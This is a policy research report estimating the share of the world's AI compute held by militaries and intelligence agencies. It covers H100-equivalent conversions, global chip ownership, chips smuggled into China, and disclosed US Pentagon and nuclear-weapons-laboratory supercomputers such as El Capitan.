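# How much AI compute militaries and intelligence agencies control

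## What is being estimated, and what counts as military compute

Military AI compute is the computing power that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to train and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialized chips in data centers. Governments own some of these data centers, but companies own many more and rent capacity to governments. No government publishes the total that its forces and agencies own or rent, so researchers have to estimate it from disclosed machines, budgets, contracts and chip sales.

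The number would matter if states agreed to a declaration rule, meaning a duty to report the location, size or owner of computing clusters to an international body or to other states. Because governments guard their military sites closely, many would probably insist on a military exemption, a clause that frees defense or national-security facilities from the rule. Other states could more or less ignore the exemption if it left a tenth of a percent of compute undeclared, but if it left out a fifth, they would learn rather little from the declarations about what a rival could build.

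The armed forces want more compute than they have now. In 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called compute the "high-octane fuel" that troops must never run out of. DefenseScoop, which reported the remark, described the supply of compute as a major bottleneck.

### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It does many of these multiplications at once. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks chips and data centers, and much of the public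 evidence on the world's stock comes from it. Because accelerators are expensive and use a lot of power, large numbers of them tend to leave traces in budgets and in electricity supply.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output is good. In inference, users run the finished model. The largest training runs occupy large numbers of linked chips for months. Inference divides easily into small jobs, which an agency can spread over several modest sites. Most day-to-day military use is presumably inference, but a treaty on AI development would be more concerned with training.

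A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. It can be hard to say where one cluster ends. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) considered four boundaries: a single building, a single campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and no limit. They chose the campus because well-connected chips often span several buildings, and public reports almost never give enough detail about locations or networks to apply the last two options. They acknowledged that some companies have trained large models across more than one campus, which this definition does not capture.

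This report calls a cluster "frontier-scale" if it has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents on one site, a working convention for clusters that could take part in one of the largest training runs. The largest known site earlier in 2026, the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Much smaller clusters can still do serious work. The AI company Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Even at two or three H100-equivalents per chip, that cluster is far below the threshold.

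The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the unit that makes different chips comparable. Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for one H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

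"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits to store each number. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead.

Older government machines often contain the A100, the model before the H100. Its data sheet lists 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second (Nvidia, 2021). Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the chip's speed when certain entries in the grids are zero. The H100's dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion. One A100 therefore equals 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.315 H100e, and a machine with 1,000 of them equals about 315 H100e. Dividing the A100's sparse figure, 1,248 trillion, by the H100's dense one would give 0.63 and double the machine's apparent size. Press releases about supercomputers often omit which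 figure they use, so this mistake is easy to make.

Newer chips count for more than one H100e each; a TPUv7, for example, counts for about 2.3. If a defense ministry announced only "10,000 AI chips", that could mean about 3,200 H100e if the chips were A100s or 23,000 H100e if they were TPUv7s.

### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures peak arithmetic but not memory, which often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia's H200 and H100 count the same in H100e because their arithmetic is the same, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and moves data in and out of it about 40 percent faster, according to the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export controls. Pilz and colleagues put its raw computing power at a seventh of the H100's, yet it performs comparably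 on some inference work. A military that mainly runs models could get considerably more out of a stock of H20s than their H100e total suggests.

Epoch AI has begun to address this with an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The index may prove to be a better measure for military use. For now, peak arithmetic has the advantage that it can be calculated for almost any machine whose chips are known.

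Number formats cause a further distortion. The A100 handles 8-bit whole numbers but lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that Nvidia introduced with the H100 for training. Nvidia (2022) therefore compared the H100's speed in the new format with the A100's speed at 16 bits and reported that the H100 was 6.4 times as fast, twice the ratio that the H100e conversion implies. For a developer who trains in the new format, an A100 is worth closer to 0.16 H100e than 0.32.

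A cluster with slow links between its chips wastes much of their computing power during a large training run, though Pilz and colleagues note that an owner can usually fix this for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. They also warn that Chinese chips may fall short of their theoretical performance because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Even good hardware falls short of its peak speed in real use. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project on filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each of its 128 H100s, or 56 percent of the chip's dense 16-bit peak. For frontier models, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 70 percent. These percentages are hard to compare exactly because number formats and model designs differ, but two clusters with the same H100e rating could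 plausibly differ by a factor of almost two in the training work they deliver.

Some of these errors cancel when military compute is expressed as a share of the world total. If military chips were the same models as civilian ones and ran equally well, any weakness in the unit would distort the military and world totals by the same proportion. The errors cancel less well where military machines are older than civilian ones, or where a country's forces depend on a different make of chip.

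### The undeclared share

The quantity to estimate is the undeclared share: exempt compute divided by all compute.

$$\text{undeclared share} = \frac{\text{compute that the military exemption frees from declaration (H100e)}}{\text{all compute, exempt compute included (H100e)}}$$

The military and world figures must refer to the same date, because the world's 8-bit capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. If an analyst divides the military stock from late 2025 by the world total for late 2026, and both grew at the same rate in between, the resulting share is too low by a factor of 2.6. A smaller mismatch arises because Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor books the sale, whereas governments tend to announce a machine once it runs, which can be weeks or months after delivery.

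A share also doesn't show how the chips are distributed across sites. If the world has ten million H100e, an undeclared one percent is 100,000 H100e. That would be a frontier-scale cluster if it were all on one campus, but spread over fifty bases it would support a lot of inference and no frontier training run. Any finding about the share therefore also needs a finding about the largest single site that could go undeclared.

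### Owned, dedicated and shared compute

The choice that moves the answer most comes before any measurement. It is the choice of which chips to call military.

Owned compute means accelerators that belong to a defense or intelligence body. The Trump administration has approved a $9 billion request to buy AI chips for the CIA and the National Security Agency and to develop federal data centers for them, according to the trade-press article *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*. These chips would count as owned compute once the agencies had them.

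Dedicated compute is capacity that a company owns and reserves for defense or intelligence customers. It is usually a cloud region for classified work, cut off from the public internet and open only to approved government users. Shared compute is ordinary commercial capacity that runs defense or intelligence work alongside other customers' work. For example, an officer who sends an unclassified document to a commercial model uses shared compute for a few seconds, and the same chips then serve other customers.

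A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the world has 10 million H100e. One country's defense ministry owns 50,000, and a cloud company reserves another 150,000 for the ministry and the country's intelligence agencies. Defense work also uses 5 percent of a commercial fleet of 2 million H100e, or 100,000 H100e. No other country has any military compute.

| What counts as military | Exempt compute (H100e) | Undeclared share |
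|---|---|---|
| Owned | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| Owned and dedicated | 200,000 | 2% |
| Owned, dedicated and the defense portion of shared | 300,000 | 3% |

The share rises sixfold across the rows, even though the facts are the same in each. The last row is also a mild case, because it assumes that the company would declare its commercial fleet and leave out only the 5 percent that serves defense. A declaration rule would more likely apply to whole facilities. If the exemption covered every site where some defense work runs, the whole fleet of 2 million would drop out of the declarations and the share would rise to 22 percent. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the wording of an exemption could affect the share more than the number of chips a ministry owns.

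Existing statistics do not settle the choice, because none of them has a military category. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. It counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, such as Amazon or Microsoft, whether the compute is dedicated or shared. US national laboratories fall into a mixed category labeled "Other". The "China" category covers chips sold to Chinese companies and does not imply state ownership. A companion dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, estimates use by leading AI developers, but not by defense ministries.

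Pilz and colleagues come closer by separating private from public owners. In their data, the public share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025. The public category includes universities and civilian science, so the 15 percent does not measure military compute. It is also not an upper limit, because the category leaves out company machines that agencies may rent, as the researchers note. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and probably overrepresents government systems.

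For these reasons owned, dedicated and shared compute stay on separate lines in the estimate, and any sum of them names its parts.

### Which institutions and chips count

Some institutions are military in one sense and civilian in another, so the estimate needs fixed rules for them.

This report counts nuclear weapons laboratories as military because their main task is to design and maintain warheads, and because a state would have an obvious motive to claim an exemption for them. It lists them on a separate line so that readers who consider warhead simulators irrelevant to AI can subtract them. Their machines are large enough to dominate the total compute that a defense establishment discloses. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 22 percent of the performance of the leading company system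 at the time. However, its accelerator, AMD's MI300A, was designed more for scientific computing than for AI, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

The estimate excludes civilian science laboratories, even when the ministry that funds them also funds weapons laboratories. In the United States, the Department of Energy funds both weapons laboratories and laboratories that mostly do open research, and the estimate includes only the first group. This will miss some classified projects run on civilian machines, but counting all of the civilian laboratories' compute would add far more climate modeling and materials research than military work.

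Two kinds of compute go on a list of doubtful cases. The first is clusters that defense contractors own and use for their own engineering. A contractor that builds military aircraft may also build airliners, and outsiders can seldom tell which project a cluster serves. If the contractor reserves a cluster for a defense ministry, however, it clearly counts as dedicated compute. The second is compute at military universities. The armed forces own these universities, but much of the research there is hard to distinguish from research at any technical university. Whether an exemption would cover either group depends on its wording, and a government that wanted to hide capacity might use both.

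Military compute here excludes chips inside weapons and vehicles. An army may own many drones and tanks with processors that run trained models, but these processors are scattered and mostly unconnected, so nobody can pool them for a large training run, and a rule about clusters would not cover them. Counting them would also inflate the military share, because the world total omits most such chips. You et al. count the flagship AI chips of five designers, which go into data centers, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* includes a GPU or TPU only if someone has used it to train a notable model or a major cloud company rents it out for AI work.

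Supercomputers that contain only ordinary processors, such as many older machines for weather forecasting, drop out for the same reason.

The estimate starts with the world's total AI compute, which is the denominator. It then covers the machines the US government has disclosed, what US defense budgets could buy beyond them, and the commercial capacity that cloud companies set aside for classified work. China requires a different method because much of the public evidence on its military purchases is in tenders, and the record for France, Britain and other states is different again. The last steps are to check for undisclosed clusters using chip sales and power use, and then to calculate the share.

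## How much AI compute the world has, and who owns it

Chip designers had sold AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total has probably doubled since. Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so both numbers are estimates, and any errors in them carry over to figures for the military share.

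### From company revenue to a chip count

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it uses remarks from earnings calls to split each company's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price from analysts and the press. AMD, for instance, disclosed more than $5 billion of revenue from its Instinct accelerators in 2024. If all of it had come from the main model, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 chips.

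For Google's TPUs, You and colleagues start from what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and orders their manufacture. Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have attributed 65 to 70 percent of its AI revenue to custom accelerators. You and colleagues estimate Google's share of the accelerator revenue and divide it by a chip price that they estimate from production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, they mostly combine other analysts' production estimates.

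The count is weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that two large Amazon campuses had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, judged that this was about half of the total, and put the total at 2.5 million. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, as Epoch AI noted that September. Some of the gap may be chips that Amazon had received but not installed. Even if the whole gap is error, it is about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of the world total. A proportional error for Nvidia would matter far more, since its chips made up over 13 million of the 20 million H100e. But the evidence is best for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its main chip generations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses those disclosures to check the revenue model.

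Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia regularly reports the share of its data-center revenue that comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half, and several analysts have estimated each customer's part of that share. Epoch AI adjusts those estimates to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' capital spending. For most of 2025, this gives Microsoft 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta about 13 percent, Amazon and Google about 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 percent. These buyers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less per chip than smaller ones, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

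Where a company discloses its power capacity, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from that instead. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the surrounding equipment. Using similar figures for newer chips, Epoch AI converted CoreWeave's later power disclosures into 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. At market rents the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Nobody can repeat this estimate for a defense ministry that doesn't publish its power capacity, and a ministry has no computing revenue to check it against.

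Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a value for each input from its plausible range, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The headline figure is the median result, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark a 90 percent interval. For most chips, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

These figures count chips sold, including those not yet running. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. Epoch AI's more recent modeling uses a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter in the middle, so 16 million is the better guess. Dividing a running military computer's capacity by the 20 million H100e sold, instead of the 16 million running, makes its share look a fifth smaller.

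### The total in late 2026

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The capacity that chip designers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

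These rates allow a rough extrapolation to the end of September 2026. The difference between 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million a quarter earlier implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 1.26-fold a quarter, so the total after three more quarters would be:

$$20 + 4 \times (1.26 + 1.26^2 + 1.26^3) \approx 39 \text{ million H100e}$$

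Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit capacity to the 16 million of September 2025 gives about 42 million, close to the previous estimate. A sensible working total for chips sold is therefore 40 million H100e, with about 31 million H100e running if the lag is one quarter. Neither is a published Epoch AI figure. A range of 30 to 50 million sold should cover errors in the starting stock and growth rate, though that range is a judgment, not the result of a simulation.

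Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By comparison, Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was equivalent to a little under 4 million H100s.

At this pace, a military has to buy a lot of compute just to keep its share. A defense ministry that held 100,000 H100e throughout would have had 1.5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2024, 0.5 percent a year later, and about 0.25 percent by September 2026.

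### The owners

Five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google, the largest single owner, had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Owner, end of 2025 | Compute sold (million H100e) | Share of world |
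|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.2 | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.6 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 | 16% |

The last row is what remains of 20 million after the others.

These shares are nearly a year old. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its hyperscaler analysis because the data were not final, and it is unclear whether the hyperscalers' share has kept rising since then. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that customers outside the top five had led its growth. Anthropic has also started to buy TPUs for itself and could end up with 10 to 20 percent of the year's production. Google, however, has been taking delivery of TPUs faster than ever. The hyperscalers probably still own around 70 percent.

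In 2019, the public sector still owned most of the computing performance in the sample of about 500 systems that Pilz and colleagues compiled. Its share had fallen to 15 percent by March 2025, when the data end, though the sample's limits make the decline more reliable than the exact figure. The figure is also out of date, because chip designers have sold roughly three-quarters of the world's current stock since then, mostly to hyperscalers. Unless governments have been buying at the same rate unnoticed, the public share is now well below 15 percent.

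Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which owns almost no chips, used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and xAI add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million then running. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the other 10 million. Much of that compute runs recommendation systems and smaller companies' models, and the 10 million also includes whatever defense agencies rent from the hyperscalers.

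### China and the smuggled chips

Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5 percent. Chinese companies had officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022, and You et al. estimate that Huawei produced another 180,000 in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The total is about 1.1 million, not counting a small number of AMD chips. *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, gives 1.16 million for the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. China's share still fell over the period because American companies bought chips faster. Sales data cannot show how much of China's compute serves the PLA.

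Smuggled chips come on top of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100e that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

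The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have uncovered 10 to 80 percent of the diverted chips, which is the main reason its range is so wide. An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000 H100e, but its range mostly overlaps Epoch AI's.

The world total already includes the smuggled chips, since Nvidia recorded them as sales. Counting 660,000 of them as China's raises its share from about 6 to 9 percent, and the low and high ends of the range give 7 and 14 percent. Customs records also suggest a higher share. Using these and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72 percent in the United States. This estimate counts chips by location rather than owner, so it need not match China's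 share by ownership, but smuggling may well explain much of the difference.

### What "Other" contains

Epoch AI groups the owners it cannot identify individually under "Other". At the end of 2025, they held roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, or somewhat more than 3 million H100e. The remainder in the table above is about the same.

Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of the compute in the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists companies that buy chips to run their own models, research organizations such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" to mean projects that governments outside the United States promote in the national interest. They brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. Despite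 the name, companies own most of these projects. "Other" presumably also includes some of the smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that they passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies rather than the largest buyers.

Militaries and intelligence agencies are not listed separately here either. Chips they buy directly are most likely counted under "Other", so that category is a useful upper limit on hidden purchases. Capacity they rent from a hyperscaler is included in the 71 percent.

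### The largest sites

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers, mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. As of 10 June 2026, its tracker had 25 sites with at least 100,000 H100e each, 23 of them in the United States. Together they held about 6.8 million H100e, so most of the world's compute was in smaller sites or sites the tracker doesn't cover. The tracker lists no defense or intelligence body as an owner or user of any of the 25, although a few of those entries are blank.

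| Site | Owner | H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceX | about 1.1 million | July 2026 (projection) |
| Prometheus, United States | Meta | 760,000 | May 2026 |
| New Carlisle, United States | Amazon | 690,000 | March 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | Oracle | 510,000 | May 2026 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 130,000 | January 2026 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | August 2026 |

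Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate. That implies about 1.16 million H100e for Colossus 2, close to the projection in the table. Horinger is still below the 100,000 threshold, but Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that it will reach 104,000 in late December, when another building opens. The site has 170 megawatts for computing equipment and gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 860 at Abilene. Anyone who estimated a Chinese site's compute from its power supply and assumed American chips would overestimate it by a factor of almost two.

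The threshold of 100,000 H100e looks low compared with these sites. Colossus 1 set a world record when it reached that size in September 2024, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. A cluster of that size now has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity and could supply only a small part of the compute for the largest training runs.

There is still a good case for keeping it, because a cluster doesn't become less capable when somebody else builds a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so 100,000 H100e would be enough for several. A military site of that size would be well behind the leading companies, but it could train powerful models, and other states would want to know about it.

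## Counting the machines the US government has disclosed

The US government has disclosed military machines with a total of about 55,000 H100e of compute, roughly 0.14 percent of the 40 million H100e that chip designers had sold by September 2026. One computer at a nuclear weapons laboratory accounts for more than four-fifths of the disclosed total, and the Pentagon's disclosed machines account for less than 1 percent.

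### The Pentagon's supercomputing program

The Defense Department provides supercomputers to its scientists and engineers through the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). According to HPCMP's *Computation Centers*, the program's five centers let researchers model and test defense systems when physical trials would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. The program publishes unusually detailed hardware lists, so most of its accelerators can be counted.

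HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems* lists how many nodes (individual servers) each computer has and which chips they contain. The Navy's Nautilus, for example, has 1,384 standard nodes without accelerators and 32 AI nodes with four A100s each, for a total of 128 A100s, or about 40 H100e. Raider, at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio, also has 128 A100s for machine learning. Narwhal, Warhawk and SCOUT use Nvidia's older V100 and T4 chips. If each of these is equivalent to roughly 0.06 H100e, the 864 chips add only about 50 H100e.

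That list, whose maintenance notices date from October 2024, leaves out several machines that have been announced. The hardware company Liqid delivered two computers with a total of 360 A100s to the Army Research Laboratory under a $32 million contract. The same laboratory was due to receive a system with 64 of AMD's MI250 accelerators, according to HPCMP's *New HPC systems at the Army Research Laboratory DoD Supercomputing Research Center*. The Navy's Blueback has 128 MI300As. The newest purchase, described in HPCMP's *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center*, is a pair of Air Force machines with 64 H100s. The program expected to put them into service in 2026.

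The total is 1,736 accelerators, or about 450 H100e. About a hundred graphics cards, used mostly for visualization, would add perhaps 25 H100e. Most of the program's ample computing power comes from ordinary processors. Its Carpenter system in Mississippi, for example, has 313,344 processor cores and only eight graphics cards. This design suits simulations of airflow or ocean currents, which often run on software written for ordinary processors, but the system adds almost nothing to a count of AI compute.

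In July 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, opened a machine that *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (Seck 2026) describes as the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. It is a single rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which the school received under a research agreement with Nvidia. At two to three H100e per chip, the rack equals about 140 to 220 H100e. That is more than any one machine in the program's published lists and about 40 percent of the combined total of all the machines listed. The rack is on the list of doubtful cases, and not in the subtotal, because the school is a military university.

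Research teams in the armed services can also apply for their own computers, but these are small too. HPCMP's *FY26 Solicitation for Interest in Submitting DHPI Proposals* caps hardware funding at $2 million per system unless the program's leaders approve more in writing. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, $2 million would buy 58 chips, with nothing left for servers or networking.

### What the TOP500 list can add

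The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using results that their owners submit. In the test, called Linpack, each machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a machine with a high rank doesn't necessarily have much AI compute. The leader in November 2026 was China's LineShine, about 21 percent faster than El Capitan in second place. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), LineShine has no accelerators, so it counts as zero H100e here.

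The TOP500 list usually gives the number of cores rather than accelerators, but the number of accelerators can be calculated for machines that use the MI300A. AMD specifies 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units for each chip, and the TOP500 counts these together as 252 cores. The entry for Blueback's accelerators has 32,256 cores, which divided by 252 gives exactly 128 chips, the number that HPCMP announced.

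Blueback ranked 216th in the TOP500 in June 2025 with 128 chips, so a military cluster with a few hundred scientific accelerators would make the list if its owner submitted a result. However, few military entries add to the count. For example, the TOP500 lists only ordinary processors for an Army Research Laboratory computer that ranked 309th in June 2026.

The TOP500 list is also becoming a worse guide to new hardware. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that only 27 of the 500 systems in the November edition were new, the fewest in the list's history. The organizers think growth has moved to AI data centers, whose owners have little reason to run Linpack.

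### El Capitan, from chips to a share of the world

El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of three laboratories that look after the American nuclear arsenal. The supercomputer mainly simulates warheads so that the government can judge their safety and reliability without testing them underground, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*.

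Public sources give three different chip counts for El Capitan. One page from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists 11,520 nodes with four MI300As each, or 46,080 chips. LLNL's *Reference Systems* page lists the same number of nodes but only 44,544 chips. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,340,000 cores, which works out to 45,000 chips.

The lower Livermore figure probably dates from the machine's debut. Lockwood's *El Capitan* describes the system that topped the list in November 2024 as having 87 cabinets and 44,544 chips. The current hardware page shows 90 cabinets. Each cabinet holds 128 nodes, or 512 chips, so the three extra cabinets account for the full difference of 1,536 chips. The TOP500 figure falls in between, perhaps because some nodes were not used in the benchmark run. The best count for the installed machine is therefore 46,080 chips.

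AMD gives the MI300A a dense 8-bit peak of 1,961.2 trillion operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100. The two chips are almost equal by this measure:

$$46{,}080 \times \frac{1{,}961.2}{1{,}979} \approx 45{,}700 \text{ H100e}$$

The debut count would give about 44,100 H100e, so the choice between the Livermore pages changes the result by only 3 percent.

This calculation conflicts with a table on Livermore's hardware page, which lists the system's 16-bit peak as about 18,200 quadrillion operations per second. AMD's specifications imply about 45,000 quadrillion. If Livermore's figure were right, and 8-bit work ran twice as fast, El Capitan would be worth only about 18,000 H100e. But the error is more likely to be in the table than in AMD's data sheet, because the table's 32-bit total is also about a third lower than the page's own per-chip figures imply.

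The last step is to divide by the world total:

$$\frac{45{,}700}{40{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.11\%$$

El Capitan accounts for 0.09 to 0.15 percent of the H100e sold, assuming a plausible total of 30 to 50 million. It accounts for 0.15 percent of the 31 million H100e that were probably running in September 2026.

At the end of 2024, shortly after its debut, El Capitan had almost 0.7 percent of all the AI compute sold. Its share has since fallen by more than half, even though it has gained three cabinets.

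El Capitan's H100e rating probably overstates its importance to military AI today, because Livermore bought it for simulation. For a declaration rule, though, the machine's capability matters more than its current use. Its owner could use it for AI training without buying more chips, although its performance would depend on the software. Even then, it would have less than half the compute of a frontier-scale cluster.

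### The other weapons-laboratory machines

El Capitan has three smaller companion systems that use the same chip. Livermore owns two, Tuolumne with 4,608 chips and rzAdams with 512. The third, El Dorado, has 1,536 chips and is at Sandia National Laboratories. Together, the three add about 6,600 H100e. Tuolumne mostly serves open science, such as fusion research and earthquake modeling. This count includes it because a weapons laboratory owns it, but a narrowly worded exemption might not cover it.

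Los Alamos National Laboratory, the third weapons laboratory, has Venado. When the laboratory unveiled it in 2024, it said Venado had 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a CPU with one GPU of the H100's generation. That is about 2,600 H100e.

Two larger machines, Mission and Vision, should follow at Los Alamos. HPE, which is building both, has said Mission will serve national security work and Vision unclassified research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes Vision as building on Venado. Both will use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. NNSA, the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons laboratories, expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA 2026). Neither its announcement nor HPE's gives a chip count, and the total excludes both machines.

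| System | Owner | Chip | Chips | Date of evidence | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean and Kay | Army Research Laboratory | A100 | 360 | 2023 | 114 |
| HPE EX-4000 | Army Research Laboratory | MI250 | 64 | 2023 (planned) | 12 |
| Nautilus | Navy | A100 | 128 | October 2024 | 40 |
| Raider | Air Force Research Laboratory | A100 | 128 | October 2024 | 40 |
| Narwhal, Warhawk and SCOUT | Navy, Air Force and Army | V100, T4 | 864 | October 2024 | about 50 |
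| Blueback | Navy | MI300A | 128 | June 2025 | 127 |
| Two new HPE systems | Air Force Research Laboratory | H100 NVL | 64 | 2026 (planned) | about 64 |
| **Pentagon program** | | | **1,736** | | **about 450** |
| El Capitan | Livermore | MI300A | 46,080 | June 2026 | 45,700 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | MI300A | 4,608 | November 2024 | 4,600 |
| rzAdams | Livermore | MI300A | 512 | November 2024 | 500 |
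| El Dorado | Sandia | MI300A | 1,536 | November 2024 | 1,500 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Grace Hopper | 2,560 | 2024 | 2,600 |
| **Weapons laboratories** | | | **55,296** | | **about 54,800** |

The row for the V100s and T4s uses an assumed conversion rate. The H100 NVL is somewhat slower than the standard H100, so counting each one as one H100e slightly overstates its compute.

The largest disclosed military site is Livermore, with about 50,700 H100e, half the frontier-scale threshold. The laboratory could not easily pool all of this compute, because El Capitan is in a secure facility while Tuolumne and rzAdams are on separate networks.

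### The civilian science machines

The military total excludes the Energy Department's civilian laboratories, but excluding every laboratory the department owns would change the result a lot.

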